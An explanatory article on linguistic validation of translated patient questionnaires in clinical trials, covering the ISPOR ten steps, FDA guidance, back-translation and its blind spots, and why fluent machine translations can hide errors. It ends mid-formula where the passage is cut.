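# Linguistic validation in clinical research as a model for checking AI translations

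## What linguistic validation is and why questionnaires need it

Linguistic validation is the documented process by which clinical researchers translate a patient questionnaire and check that it keeps its meaning for the people who will answer it. Several translators and reviewers work on each language version, and a few patients then tell an interviewer what they think each question means. The process is used mainly in multinational clinical trials, where answers in different languages are analyzed together. *Use of AI within COA linguistic validation and eCOA migration processes* (McKown, Arnold and colleagues, 2026) describes the work as time-consuming and expensive, and suggests that artificial intelligence could make it more efficient. Whether that would be safe depends on which problems the process is meant to detect.

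### Fluency, accuracy and conceptual equivalence

One simple questionnaire item is "How bad was your worst pain in the past 24 hours?", answered from 0 to 10. *Patient-Focused Drug Development* (2025), the US Food and Drug Administration's current guidance on such measures, gives worst pain over 24 hours as its example of a narrow concept that one question can cover. A translator might write "¿Qué tan intenso fue su dolor en las últimas 24 horas?", which is correct Spanish but means "How intense was your pain in the past 24 hours?", leaving out "worst". A patient whose pain was 3 for most of the day but reached 8 for an hour should answer 8 to the English item and would probably answer 3 or 4 to the Spanish one. Writing "en los últimos días" (in the last few days) would seem just as harmless, but it would change the time frame.

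The Spanish sentence is fluent, meaning correct and natural for a native reader. It is not accurate, because accuracy depends on how the translation compares with the source, and the translation leaves out a word. Someone reviewing only for fluency would pass it, because they read the translation without the source and cannot tell that a word is missing.

A trial needs conceptual equivalence, which means that the two language versions ask about the same thing in the same strength, even if the words differ. *Guidelines for the Process of Cross-Cultural Adaptation of Self-Report Measures* (Beaton, Bombardier and colleagues, 2000) gives the example "Do you have difficulty eating with a fork?" If people in the target country do not eat with forks, the answers will be worthless even if the translation is perfect. Replacing the fork with whatever people there do use makes the translation less accurate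 but improves the question. Another example in the paper, "feeling downhearted and blue", comes from the SF-36, a widely used general health questionnaire, and the translator also has to change its wording to keep the meaning. The item "seeing your family as much as you would like" is harder to fix. The dictionary word for "family" may be right, but it brings to mind a spouse and children in one culture and some forty relatives in another.

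Sometimes the source question is ambiguous. *Cross-Cultural Adaptation of Health-Related Quality of Life Measures* (Guillemin, Bombardier and Beaton, 1993) discusses the question "are you able to bend?", which could refer to the arm, the back or the knees. In many languages, it is hard to translate this without choosing one. Each choice is defensible as a translation of the English, but only the people who wrote the questionnaire know which one they meant. Translators therefore now usually work with a concept definition, a note on what each item is meant to measure.

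Beaton and colleagues sort such problems into four types of equivalence (semantic, idiomatic, experiential and conceptual) and use "conceptual" only for cases like the family item. Current usage is looser, and the looser sense is the one that matters for a trial. The University of North Dakota's *Back-Translation Guidelines*, for instance, give the general aim as producing versions that are conceptually equivalent, are equally natural to their readers, and perform in practically the same way.

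### Why trials pool answers across languages

A patient-reported outcome measure is a questionnaire in which patients report their own symptoms, functioning or quality of life. It is one type of clinical outcome assessment, along with ratings by clinicians, reports by observers such as parents, and performance tests such as a timed walk. At the end of 2025, 42 of the 67 projects in FDA's program for qualifying these assessments were patient-reported measures, according to *Update on FDA’s COA Qualification Program, ISTAND Program, and Patient-Focused Drug Development* (Reasner, Sekar and Bent, 2026).

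Nobody can report pain, nausea or fatigue better than the patient. FDA's older guidance, *Patient-Reported Outcome Measures* (2009), notes that when only the patient can know a symptom, there is no gold standard to check a score against. A laboratory can test a reference sample to find out whether its blood test is miscalibrated, but no equivalent exists for a question about nausea. A mistranslated question therefore produces scores that look like any others.

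Trials pool answers given in different languages because they recruit in many countries. They translate existing questionnaires because writing new ones or leaving patients out would be worse. Guillemin and colleagues counted over 160 quality-of-life measures in the literature of 1991 alone, nearly all of them in English, and judged that writing a new one for each country would take too long. If a trial leaves out patients who do not speak the original language, its findings may not apply to everyone who will use the product. For this reason, in its guidance on medical devices, *Principles for Selecting, Developing, Modifying, and Adapting Patient-Reported Outcome Instruments* (2022), FDA asks sponsors (the companies or institutions that run trials) to consider offering questionnaires in several languages.

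The harm one bad item can do depends on whether it shifts the scores or changes what they measure. In a hypothetical trial, 40 percent of the patients answer the Spanish pain item above.

Suppose first that the missing "worst" only lowers Spanish speakers' scores, by 2 points each, in both the drug group and the placebo group. Randomization puts roughly equal numbers of Spanish speakers in each group, so the shift mostly cancels when the statisticians subtract one group's average from the other's. Mixing the two versions still adds 0.4 × 0.6 × 2² = 0.96 to the variance of the scores. If the standard deviation was 2.5 points (a variance of 6.25), the trial now needs about 15 percent more patients for the same precision, unless the analysis adjusts for language. The shift is a bigger problem when someone uses the raw scores, because then it doesn't cancel. A trial that admits only patients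 with a worst pain of at least 4 would turn away Spanish speakers who qualify, and a study with no control group would misstate how ill its patients were.

Now suppose that the drug acts differently on the two kinds of pain. It flattens the peaks, lowering worst pain by 2 points, and hardly touches the background, lowering ordinary pain by 0.5. The pooled effect is then

0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.4 points,

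so the trial understates the drug's effect on worst pain by 30 percent. Recruiting more patients only makes the wrong figure more precise. With a drug that works mainly on background pain, the same mistranslation would overstate the benefit.

In a questionnaire that averages ten items, one faulty item affects only a tenth of the score. Poorly translated answer options can do more damage because the same options usually repeat under every item. If the words for "moderate" and "severe" are closer in meaning in one language than in another, they can distort scores across the whole questionnaire. Guillemin and colleagues therefore ask reviewers to check that the steps between answers stay equal.

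The arithmetic shows what could happen, but not that it often does. Beaton and colleagues wrote that a poor translation process may produce a questionnaire that is not equivalent to the original, and that this limits comparison across languages. They offered this as their "best understanding to date", not as a measured effect. The case for linguistic validation began as a reasonable argument from how measurement works, with rather little data on how large the bias is in practice.

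### From Brislin to the 2005 consensus

The best-known check in the procedure is back-translation. A translator, who ideally has not seen the original, translates the text back into the source language so that the original's writers can compare the result with their text even if they cannot read the translation. The method came into health research from cross-cultural psychology. In *Back-Translation for Cross-Cultural Research*, Brislin (1970) had 94 bilinguals at the University of Guam, representing ten languages, translate or back-translate six essays. The essays covered three content areas at two levels of difficulty so that he could study what affects translation quality. He also tried five criteria for judging whether two versions were equivalent. Even in this early work, some criteria compared the meaning of the texts, while others rested on predictions that people would respond similarly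 to the original and the translation.

Mohamed (2016), in *Are We Asking the Same Questions in Different Contexts*, credits Brislin with four techniques: back-translation, committee review, a pretest, and a "bilingual technique", in which people who know both languages answer both versions. Much of the later work in health research recombines these techniques.

Guillemin and colleagues brought the methods together for quality-of-life questionnaires in 1993. They searched the literature from 1966 to 1992, found 712 references, and ended up with only 17 adaptations that they could assess. Their guidelines have five parts:

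- at least two independent translations
- as many back-translations as there are translations
- a multidisciplinary committee that compares the versions
- a pretest
- where relevant, a fresh look at how the scoring weights the items

Two of the authors then graded the 17 studies against these guidelines, without seeing the names of the researchers or journals. They agreed well with each other (weighted kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, ranged from 0.66 to 0.93), which shows that reviewers can apply the guidelines consistently. The grading does not show whether following the guidelines produces better questionnaires, and Guillemin and colleagues acknowledged that further research would have to separate the essential steps from the optional ones.

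Seven years later, Beaton and colleagues turned the guidelines into a sequence of steps with assigned roles. Two people translate the questionnaire into their mother tongue, but only one of them knows what it is meant to measure. The other preferably has no medical background either, because a naive reader is more likely to notice that an item can mean something else. They merge their versions while an observer keeps a written record. Two more translators, who also don't know what the questionnaire is meant to measure, translate the merged version back into the original language. A committee of methodologists, health professionals, language professionals and all the translators then agrees on a version for testing, and 30 to 40 people from the target setting complete it and explain what they thought each item and answer meant. Finally, the questionnaire's developers or a coordinating committee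 audit the paperwork.

Beaton and colleagues warned that a back-translation that matches the original does not prove the translation is good, since the translation may be consistently wrong. Even a sound adaptation may measure differently in a new population if some everyday task is harder or easier there, so they recommended separate statistical testing afterwards.

By the early 2000s, several groups had their own versions of linguistic validation. In 2005, a task force of ISPOR, a professional society for health economics and outcomes research, agreed on a common set of steps. McKown and colleagues report that regulators, researchers and trial staff have since accepted approaches consistent with these steps as best practice.

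### What FDA recommends

FDA's guidance is not binding, and "should" in it means that the agency recommends something but does not require it. Still, a company that wants to make a claim on a drug's label has good reason to follow the guidance.

In the 2025 text, FDA lists translation as one way of modifying an existing measure, along with changing the instructions, recall period or format. Some modifications hardly matter, but FDA warns that others, such as changing the recall period from 1 day to 7 days, may "in effect, create a new measure". By that reasoning, if a translator renders "the past 24 hours" as "the last few days", the trial would be using two different measures under the same name.

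FDA recommends that sponsors follow best practices for translation, citing the 2005 principles and two later papers. If sponsors still worry that groups read an item differently, they can interview patients. If the interviews suggest that a difference is likely, they can consider statistical tests, such as tests of measurement invariance, which show whether a questionnaire relates to the trait it measures in the same way across versions or groups. FDA also wants developers to write down the intended meaning of every item, answer option and instruction, because interviewers need this to judge whether a patient has understood it.

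The 2009 guidance, which FDA still lists as final, seems more demanding on this point. In it, FDA recommends evidence that the measurement properties are "adequately similar between all versions used in the clinical trial", and says it will also review the translation process. Under the 2025 sequence, a sponsor who follows the accepted process and meets no warning signs might never compare the versions statistically. Confidence in the translation would then depend heavily on the process, and on whether its steps would reveal a problem if there were one.

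In a companion guidance from 2022, FDA notes that poor translation can keep researchers from collecting comparable data. It suggests assessing how translatable a questionnaire is before translation starts, while the wording can still change. It also advises keeping the question format, the range of answers and the scoring similar across languages.

### How machines produce fluent text

Machine translation systems and large language models mostly write a sentence one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. At each step, the software computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the source sentence and the words it has already produced, then picks a likely one. Dedicated translation systems learn these probabilities largely from pairs of sentences that people have translated. A large language model learns most of them from enormous amounts of ordinary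 text, and receives the source sentence as part of its instructions. Both kinds of training make normal Spanish phrasing highly probable, so nearly all the output reads well. Accuracy depends on how strongly the source sentence influences each choice. The pain question without "worst" is just as probable a Spanish sentence as the one with it, so only the influence of the English makes the omission less likely. Good models follow the source most of the time, but a reader can't tell from the fluency of the text which items they got wrong. Older systems often garbled the grammar when they lost the meaning, which warned the reader. Fluent output also hides guesses about the source. Without a concept definition, "are you able to bend?" is as ambiguous for a model as for a human translator. Unless someone asks the model to flag ambiguities, it may well choose the back or the knees and write a fluent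 sentence about that.

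## The ten steps recommended by expert consensus

*Principles of Good Practice for the Translation and Cultural Adaptation Process* (Wild, Grove and colleagues, 2005) describes the ten steps the ISPOR task force agreed on. For each step, it explains who should do it, its purpose and the risk of leaving it out. Researchers still use the list. Henecke, Winter and colleagues (2026) reported using it as recently as August 2026, in *Swedish translation and cultural adaptation of the General Well-Being Schedule*.

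Two people work on a translation from beginning to end. The project manager, often at a contract research company, coordinates the work in every language. The in-country consultant, a native speaker of the target language with a background in health or social science, lives in the target country and runs the work there. A project manager overseeing a dozen languages can't read most of them, so several of the steps serve largely to show the manager, in English, what the translation means.

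| Step | Who does it | What passes to the next step | Risk of omission, according to Wild and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Preparation | Project manager, with the client and the questionnaire's developer | Permission to translate, concept definitions, an in-country consultant | Prosecution for breach of copyright; misinterpreted items |
| 2. Forward translation | Two or more translators, preferably including the in-country consultant | At least two independent translations | Too much of one person's style; misinterpreted items |
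| 3. Reconciliation | In-country consultant with the other translator and the project manager, or an independent translator | One merged translation | Personal style and misinterpretations stay in the text |
| 4. Back-translation | One or more professional translators, native in the source language | A version in the source language | Different content or concepts from the source; unnatural phrasing |
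| 5. Back-translation review | Project manager and in-country consultant | A revised translation | An overlooked mistranslation or omission |
| 6. Harmonization | Project manager, with back-translators or consultants for all the languages | A translation consistent with the other versions | Differences that make it hard to pool the data |
| 7. Cognitive debriefing | In-country consultant, interviewing 5 to 8 respondents | Respondents' readings and comments | Missing or inaccurate answers from people who misunderstood |
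| 8. Review of the debriefing | Project manager and in-country consultant | The final wording | Unfamiliar words; missing data; data unfit for pooling |
| 9. Proofreading | In-country consultant, a proofreader or both | A clean text | Errors in spelling, accents or grammar |
| 10. Final report | Project manager | A record of every decision | Users reject a poorly documented translation; later versions don't match it |

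### From the source to a single translation

*Translation and cultural adaptation of the Illness Invalidation Inventory* (Järemo and Arman, 2014) describes all ten steps for a short questionnaire, in enough detail to follow a single item through them. The questionnaire asks patients how often in the past year other people dismissed or failed to understand their illness. Patients answer the same eight items about each of five sources (spouse, family, medical professionals, work and social services), from 1 (never) to 5 (very often). The second item is "… thinks I should be tougher". An English speaker hardly notices that "tougher" could mean physically stronger, harder in character or better at putting up with pain.

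Most of the older guidelines skipped preparation. Wild and colleagues included it because a good deal of work has to be done before translation begins. Someone must get permission and recruit the in-country consultant. The project manager also writes explanations of the concepts for the translators, if possible with the developer, who can often clear up ambiguities. Järemo and Arman got permission from the questionnaire's designer and arranged to ask about the intention behind the items as they worked. A written note on "tougher" at this point might have prevented some of the later problems with that item.

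In forward translation, the translators work separately and aim for colloquial wording that lay people will understand. Where they differ, one may have made a mistake, or the source may be ambiguous. *German translation of the Alberta context tool and two measures* (Hoben, Mahler and colleagues, 2013) gives an example from a questionnaire for nursing home staff. The English item mentions talking to "those in positions of authority". One translator wrote the German for "people in responsible positions" and the other wrote "more highly qualified staff". A care aide might take the first to mean the home's manager and the second to mean a registered nurse. With a single translator, the team might not have noticed the ambiguity.

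The Swedish project had five forward translators, among them a credit analyst and a physician. Their Swedish for "tougher" meant "hard" or "strong".

Reconciliation was one of the steps the older guidelines agreed on least. Some used a panel of everyone involved, some an outside translator, and some a local investigator who might have written one of the translations. Wild and colleagues accept more than one arrangement but want the project manager to review the decisions, since only that person sees how the same item was translated into the other languages. Järemo and Arman merged four of their translations into two and kept the fifth unchanged, so three Swedish versions went forward where the guidelines call for one. A review committee of four, including both authors, chose the most frequent wording as long as it kept the concept. This rule protects the text from one translator's habits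 but not from a reading that most of the translators share, and the item still had "hard" or "strong" in it.

### Back-translation and its review

The back-translator should have no prior knowledge of the questionnaire, and should not see the source or any other language version before or during the work. The Spanish pain question without "worst" shows why. A back-translator who has just read the English item may supply "worst" from memory, and the back-translation will then match the source although the Spanish does not. Someone who sees only the Spanish has nowhere to get the word from. (By the same reasoning, a language model whose training data included the questionnaire is not properly blind, even if nobody shows it the source.)

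Projects that report following the ten steps do not always keep this rule. Henecke and colleagues write that all the authors attended the workshop that reconciled the two Swedish translations, and that one of them then did the back-translation. Everyone in the group was also a native speaker of Swedish, whereas the guidelines ask for a back-translator who is a native speaker of the source language. This may have done no harm in this case. The group later had to replace the word "depressed" because, as health professionals pointed out in focus groups, it refers in Swedish to a clinical diagnosis and not to a feeling. A blind back-translator would very likely have written "depressed" too, and the review would have found nothing wrong.

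The task force's discussion of this step was mostly about how closely the back-translator should follow the words. A literal back-translation keeps the wording and structure of the translated text, even where the English is stiff, while a conceptual one gives the meaning in natural English. Wild and colleagues thought that a literal version would usually be more useful for comparing with the source, but that subjective items, such as those about quality of life, might need a conceptual one. They leave it to the project manager to tell the back-translator which to produce.

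Both literal and conceptual back-translations can mislead the reviewer. Messinger, Caldieraro and colleagues (2020), in *Sydney Melancholia Prototype Index (SMPI)*, translated the item "I find that I can't look forward to anything in life" into Brazilian Portuguese, which has no equivalent of "look forward". Their reconciled version meant "I see that I cannot have any major expectations in life", which could describe a modest person as easily as a severely depressed one. The developer explained that the item was about anhedonia, the inability to feel pleasure, with regard to the future. The final Portuguese means "I think nothing will make me feel pleasure". A reviewer who compares this literal rendering with the English source may object to a good translation because the two sentences differ. A conceptual back-translator might have written "I can't look forward to anything", which would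 reassure the reviewer. But a translator with that much freedom could also have turned "no major expectations" into "can't look forward to anything", and the reviewer would then have approved the weaker version.

Projects differ in whether they use literal or conceptual back-translation. *The development and evaluation of a five-language multi-perspective standardised measure* reports a conceptual approach, because the questionnaire dealt with subjective matters. Aldhahi, Bakhsh and colleagues (2024), in *Translation and cross-cultural adaptation of an Arabic version of PROMIS®*, describe a procedure in which the language coordinator supplies both a literal and a refined back-translation of each final item. This takes more work but lets the reviewer see the wording and the intended meaning separately.

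Wild and colleagues regard the review of the back-translation as one of the most important parts of the process, and most earlier guidelines had not dealt with it specifically. The project manager compares the back-translation with the English original item by item and asks the in-country consultant about every difference. A difference may come from a mistake by the forward translators, a mistake by the back-translator, or a deliberate adaptation. The translation needs to change only if the forward translators made a mistake.

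In the Swedish project, five back-translators produced four English versions from the three Swedish ones. The committee compared them with the source and judged that they corresponded well, but found some things to fix. For example, Swedish has no direct equivalent of "an exaggerator", so "makes me feel like I am an exaggerator" became "makes me feel like I am exaggerating". Järemo and Arman list no change to "tougher" at this stage. Back-translators can easily render a Swedish word for "hard" or "strong" as "tough", which may be why nobody questioned the translation.

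### Comparison with other languages and interviews with patients

Harmonization compares all the language versions with one another. At a harmonization meeting, a back-translator for each language gives a spoken back-translation of every item, and the project manager listens for versions that differ from the others. Wild and colleagues note that such a meeting is too expensive for many clients and that nobody has shown a separate step to be necessary. In their alternative, the project manager circulates solutions to difficult items among the in-country consultants, mostly during the back-translation review. A project with only one target language may have nothing to compare, and Messinger and colleagues marked the step as not applicable.

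Järemo and Arman compared the language versions late, after the interviews, when the designer sent them the other translations. The committee checked the Swedish items against the French, German and Spanish ones, wrote "yes" or "no" beside each, and concluded that the concepts corresponded well although the style differed. The comparison gave it no reason to change the "tougher" item, but did affect the instructions for the family section. The committee had already widened "family" to "family and relatives", because the Swedish word covers only the closest members. Patients then found the section hard to answer, since their close family and their other relatives often treated them differently and they had to work out an average. The committee suggested a change to the designer, but dropped it because the Swedish version would then have differed from the rest, making the data less comparable.

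For cognitive debriefing, Järemo and Arman recruited 11 members of a patient organization for chronic pain, ten of whom had fibromyalgia. The interviewer asked them to think aloud while answering, put items into their own words, define particular words and explain their answers. The interviews took place in rounds of four, four and three patients, and the committee revised the wording after each round so that the next patients could try the new version.

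Six of the 11 commented on the "tougher" item. During this phase, the committee went back to the designer and replaced "hard" or "strong" with a Swedish word that Järemo and Arman translate as "endurable". Patients took the new word to mean "patient", which would have made it a different question, because a husband who wants his wife to be more patient isn't necessarily telling her to put up with more pain. When the committee reviewed the debriefing, it settled on "endure more". The back-translation review had not changed the item, and the second of these two later changes corrected a problem that the first had introduced. The ten steps as Wild and colleagues describe them do not require another interview after a revision, so with a single round of interviews, "endurable" could have gone into the final questionnaire.

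The recommendation to interview 5 to 8 people is a compromise. Older guidelines differed on how many people to interview and what kind. The task force wanted to avoid strict criteria that real projects couldn't meet, but still wanted enough interviews to show whether the target population would understand the text. It asked for native speakers who represent that population in sex, age, education and diagnosis. Wild and colleagues give no calculation to support the numbers. Small numbers make some sense if the purpose is to discover how people read an item rather than to estimate percentages, since one patient's clear explanation can be enough to expose a bad word. If half of all readers misunderstand an item, the chance that five respondents all get it right is only about 3 percent. But if only one reader in twenty misunderstands it, the chance that eight respondents all get it right is about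 two in three.

Proofreading comes after all the revisions, because each revision can introduce new mistakes. Wild and colleagues recommend that native speakers of the target language check spelling, accents and grammar. This is close to a fluency review, and would not have caught "endurable". The Swedish committee proofread its own text, whereas Henecke and colleagues hired a professional who had not worked on the translation.

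The final report should contain the methods and every decision, item by item. Aldhahi and colleagues describe a practical way to build this record as the work goes on. A spreadsheet called the "Item History" holds each item with all its translations, back-translations and comments in separate columns. Järemo and Arman's report shows anyone translating "tougher" into Danish or Norwegian which readings to avoid.

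### What the PRO Consortium added

In 2015, ten years after the ten steps were published, translation companies still carried them out in different ways. This was a problem for the Patient-Reported Outcome (PRO) Consortium, which the Critical Path Institute had formed in 2008 with the FDA and the pharmaceutical industry to develop new questionnaires for trials. *Patient-Reported Outcome (PRO) Consortium translation process* (Eremenco, Pease et al., 2018) describes how the Consortium drew up a more detailed procedure. Its staff compared the methods of 13 translation companies with the ISPOR steps and ended up with 17 steps. For each step, they picked the version they considered most rigorous rather than the most common one. They then dropped four steps and merged two, which left 12.

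Next they asked 16 companies for comments. Thirteen replied, and together they raised concerns about most of the steps. Five objected to requiring translators to be certified, because many of the best translators have no certificate and some countries don't offer one. The consortium changed "certified" to "qualified".

The two extra steps are a round of proofreading before the interviews and archiving the records at the end. The earlier proofreading removes typing errors before patients comment on the text. The trial sponsor's local offices must also review the translation at this point. Pharmaceutical companies wanted this because their local staff otherwise tended to ask for changes after the translation was final, when new wording could contradict the evidence from the interviews. The translation companies feared delays and unnecessary changes, so the reviewers get instructions to raise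 only critical issues.

The consortium also requires projects to decide at the start whether one version will serve every country that shares a language. For a "universal" Spanish version, translators from different countries look for wording that works in all of them. Otherwise, one country's version goes through the first steps, and two reviewers from each further country then adapt it. The consortium generally prefers universal versions because they are easier to manage and vary less, but it makes exceptions for subjects that differ from country to country, such as the use of health services. Even a universal version needs at least five interviews in each country, so a German text is tested with patients in Austria as well as Germany.

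Under the new rules, before any translation begins, the developers assess whether the wording will work outside North America and write a table that defines each item and lists acceptable alternatives. The forward translators use this table, but the back-translator is not allowed to see it, because the definitions reveal the intended meaning almost as well as the source does. When trials collect answers on electronic devices, as they now often do, the consortium wants someone to proofread the final screenshots, because a line can be lost when a programmer copies the translation into the software.

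### How EORTC works

The European Organisation for Research and Treatment of Cancer (EORTC) has its own rules for translating its widely used cancer questionnaires, set out in the manual *EORTC Quality of Life Group Translation Procedure* (Kuliś, Bottomley and colleagues, 2017). The manual does not require professional forward translators or back-translators, whereas Wild and colleagues ask for professionals in both roles. It is written for academic researchers, who usually volunteer to translate a questionnaire into their own language. EORTC compensates by requiring its Translation Unit to approve every project, read the reports, and send back questions until both sides agree on the wording.

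Much of an EORTC translation comes from earlier translations of identical or similar items, which the unit supplies to the translators. If a language already has "Have you had pain in your back?", the translator of "Have you had pain in your jaw?" changes only the noun. Instructions, time frames and answer scales stay the same unless there is a major reason to change them. This keeps the questionnaires consistent, but an old mistake can spread to new questionnaires until a translator reports it.

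The manual lists nine options for reconciliation, from taking one translation unchanged to writing a new one, which is allowed only if neither of the two is acceptable. Two people then independently back-translate the result, following its wording as closely as they can. Having a second back-translation helps the unit interpret discrepancies. If a word is missing from both English versions, it is probably missing from the translation too, but if it is missing from only one, that back-translator may have left it out.

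EORTC also asks more of its proofreader, a professional translator who checks the text for fluency and compares it with the English source for accuracy before any patient sees it. The manual then specifies interviews with 10 to 15 patients, although EORTC's website now gives the number as 10. The interviewer asks patients whether each item was difficult, confusing or upsetting and how they would put it in their own words. If the wording changes as a result, a few patients must try the new version, including those who had trouble with the old one, and the "endurable" episode shows why this retest is needed.

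### A consensus without comparative studies

The task force started with 12 sets of guidelines, including an earlier edition of EORTC's and the one by Beaton and colleagues. Some included no back-translation, while others called for one or two. The guideline writers had preferences, but the task force found a lack of published studies showing that any approach was better than the others, so it relied on discussion. A core group, set up in 2001 after open meetings had made little progress, went through the guidelines step by step and compared them with current practice. It then revised its draft with a wider group of members until both groups agreed. Where methods differed most, as with reconciliation and harmonization, the task force accepted the alternatives. Wild and colleagues thought that how a project carries out each step matters less than carrying it out in some form.

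The risks in the task force's tables are expert judgments. A project without a back-translation review may overlook an omission, but the task force had no data on how often this happens or how often the review itself overlooks one.

An editorial in the same issue of the journal made this objection bluntly. In *The Translation and Cultural Adaptation of Patient-Reported Outcome Measures*, McKenna and Doward called the principles "a synthesis of the opinions of a number of organizations", and added that no scientific evidence supported these opinions and that the procedure contained no meaningful test of the resulting translation's quality. Both had also written, with Swaine-Verdier and others, *Adapting Quality of Life Instruments*, which promoted a rival method and argued that no evidence supported the reputation of forward and backward translation as the gold standard. As Hoben and colleagues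 describe the rival method, a panel of eight to twelve professionals produces the translation together, and a panel of two to eight lay people then discusses and adapts it. There is no back-translation. The method's use for a whole family of questionnaires shows that it is workable, but not that it produces better translations. Hoben and colleagues borrowed the panel idea but kept the back-translation, partly so that the Canadian developers could get to know the German version.

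In the same issue, Lenderking's *Comments on the ISPOR Task Force Report on Translation and Adaptation* asked how much back-translation and debriefing add, and whether that is worth the cost, if two forward translations and a reconciliation already give a reasonably good text. The Swedish item suggests that debriefing can add something that the back-translation review does not. But that is one item in one project, and Järemo and Arman did not test whether "endure more" produces more accurate scores than "hard" or "strong" would.

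Wild and colleagues had reasons not to wait for better evidence. Trials were already pooling data from translated questionnaires, and companies used different methods and different names for the same method. "Pilot testing" could mean interviews with five or six patients or a small survey of 30 to 40. Existing guidelines rarely explained why a step mattered, and often described an ideal that working projects couldn't reach. Most importantly, the only practical way to check whether a new translation was equivalent to the original was statistical analysis after people had filled it in. Wild and colleagues argued that, until then, quality depends heavily on the translation method. Lenderking, despite his doubts, supports their argument by noting that almost no translation is completed by enough people for a full statistical validation. Without that validation, a trial has to rely mostly on a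 careful, documented procedure.

This is a good argument for having some agreed procedure. It doesn't show that these ten steps are the right ones, or that each is worth doing, and Wild and colleagues themselves planned to look for evidence on which approaches work better. Later guidance has mostly relied on opinion too. Eremenco and colleagues acknowledge that no gold standard exists and that they ran no comparison of their own, because the consortium needed its translations soon. Eremenco had also been a member of the 2005 task force, so the two documents are not independent. *A checklist for translating and adapting questionnaires (CTAQ) in healthcare research*, a newer set of recommendations, again rests on ratings by an expert panel, which gave an average score of 4.53 to the rule that back-translators should not have access to the original questionnaire.

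## What each check can detect in theory

The people doing a check can detect only errors that show up in the texts they can read, however careful they are. A proofreader may see only the translation, a project manager reviewing a back-translation often understands only the two English texts, and a patient in a debriefing interview has never seen the original.

### The four outcomes of a back-translation review

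A reviewer can catch an error, miss one, flag a sound translation or correctly pass it. *Assessment of Questionnaire Translations* (Behr and Hanke, 2019) gives German examples of the first three, which Behr had collected for *Assessing the use of back translation*, a study of the European Quality of Life Survey. One English item listed "campaigning" as something charities do. The translator wrote *Wahlkampf*, which was translated back as "election campaigning", exposing the error. For "I have felt downhearted and depressed", the translator chose *depressiv*, which suggests an illness more than a mood. It was translated back as "depressed", so the error stayed hidden. The phrase "a club, society or an association" came back as "an association, a collective or a federation", which looks like a mistake although the German was acceptable.

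Suppose a translation has 100 sentences, 10 of which contain errors. Suppose also that the back-translation reveals 80 percent of the errors, and that the reviewer also flags 20 percent of the correct sentences.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences with errors | 8 (error shown) | 2 (error hidden) | 10 |
| Sound sentences | 18 (false alarm) | 72 (correct pass) | 90 |

The reviewer flags 26 sentences, but only 8 of them (31 percent) contain errors. Most flags are false alarms because there are nine times as many sound sentences as faulty ones. With a better translator, who makes only 2 errors in 100 sentences, the same review would produce about 20 false alarms and fewer than 2 correct flags. The review is still useful in the original example, because if the team corrects all 8 errors and damages nothing else, the text goes from 10 errors to 2.

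In a real project, the manager knows only that 26 sentences raised questions and 74 did not. If the check flags few sentences, the translation may be good, or the check may have missed its errors. Either explanation could account for the results of the 2026 French translation of *Questionnaires on Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, in which researchers judged 195 of 201 expressions equivalent after back-translation and discussed the other six.

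False alarms are easier to count, at least roughly. *A Theoretical Framework for Back-Translation as a Quality Assessment Tool* (Tyupa, 2011) examined 37 questionnaires that a company translated into Ukrainian for clinical trials using the ten steps. The reviewers queried 43 percent of the 1,321 items, and the discussions led to changes in 10 percent of all items, so roughly three queries in four changed nothing. Some of those queries may have identified real errors that the translator defended successfully, and some of the changes may have been matters of taste.

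### How errors stay hidden

A back-translator may correct mistakes in a translation without meaning to. In *Don't fix bad translations*, Bundgaard and Nisbeth Brøgger (2018) describe how one of them, working as a translator, was asked to translate a Danish patient questionnaire into English, with no further instructions. The Danish contained a mistake equivalent to "whether the information was credibility". Most translators would write "credible", since clients normally want correct English. This translator recognized the job as a back-translation and knew that the mistake had to stay visible, because Danish patients were going to read the questionnaire. The World Health Organization's guideline makes such corrections more likely, since it asks back-translators to aim for conceptual rather than linguistic equivalence. A language model trained to write fluent text may also make them.

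An over-literal translation can stay hidden for the opposite reason, because the back-translator follows the words too closely. Somers (2005), in *Round-Trip Translation*, used Babelfish, a free online translator of the time, to translate "tit for tat" into Portuguese. The result was "melharuco para o tat", the name of a bird followed by "for the tat". Translating this nonsense back word by word restored "tit for tat".

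Somers also tested whether the quality of a round trip reflects, on average, the quality of the outward translation. Five online systems translated four texts of about 100 sentences each and translated them back. The correlation between outward and return quality was −0.04 with BLEU, a score for overlap with a reference text, and 0.61 with another overlap score. Somers considered even the higher figure far too weak to be useful. These figures are now mainly of historical interest, because the systems of 2005 translated word for word when they couldn't analyze a sentence. Neural systems rarely do this, and their round trips reflect average quality much better. But a measure of average quality doesn't show whether a particular item is right.

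Human translators can be too literal as well. *Translation Quality Assessment in Health Research* (Colina et al., 2017) discusses a cancer questionnaire whose Brazilian version translated "my thinking is clear" as "o meu pensamento é claro". This matches the English almost word for word, so it would have looked excellent in back-translation. But two patients complained, and the item's scores correlated negatively with the rest of its scale. The team changed it to "Consigo pensar claramente" (I am able to think clearly), which worked better even though it looks less faithful in back-translation.

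Other errors disappear in back-translation because the English word has a broader meaning than the foreign word the translator chose. German, French and Spanish have formal and informal words for "you", and Dept (2020), in *Why back translation is inadequate to assess quality in a translated test*, points out that both usually return as "you". A questionnaire could address patients formally on one page and informally on the next without the English reviewer noticing. In a companion article on surveys, Dept describes a question about "house burglaries" whose literal Slovak translation excluded burglaries in flats. The back-translation would still have been correct. The German *depressiv* presents the same problem, because "depressed" in English can mean either the mood or the illness. A better back-translator would not help in any of these cases, because the back-translator has made no mistake.

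A correct forward translation can still ruin an item. Dept's example is the test question "How many sides does a hexagon have?" In some languages the ordinary word for a hexagon means "six-sided figure", so the correct translation gives away the answer. A natural back-translation would restore "hexagon" and hide the problem. A very literal one might expose it, but only to a reviewer who thinks about what the question is for. Health questionnaires rarely have right answers to give away, but the fork item fails in a similar way, because its translation is correct but the question no longer measures what it was meant to measure.

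### Why two translators are not always better than one

Two forward translations help reveal errors because the translators are unlikely to make the same mistakes. Mohler, Dorer and colleagues (2016), in guidelines for cross-cultural surveys, recommend at least two translations, partly to expose oversights and personal or regional habits. If each translator gets 10 percent of the items wrong and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on only 1 percent of items (0.1 × 0.1). On another 18 percent, only one translator will be wrong, and the two versions will normally differ enough for someone to ask why.

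The benefit shrinks when the errors are correlated. If *p* is each translator's error rate and *r* is the correlation between their errors, both are wrong on a share of items equal to

*p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*).

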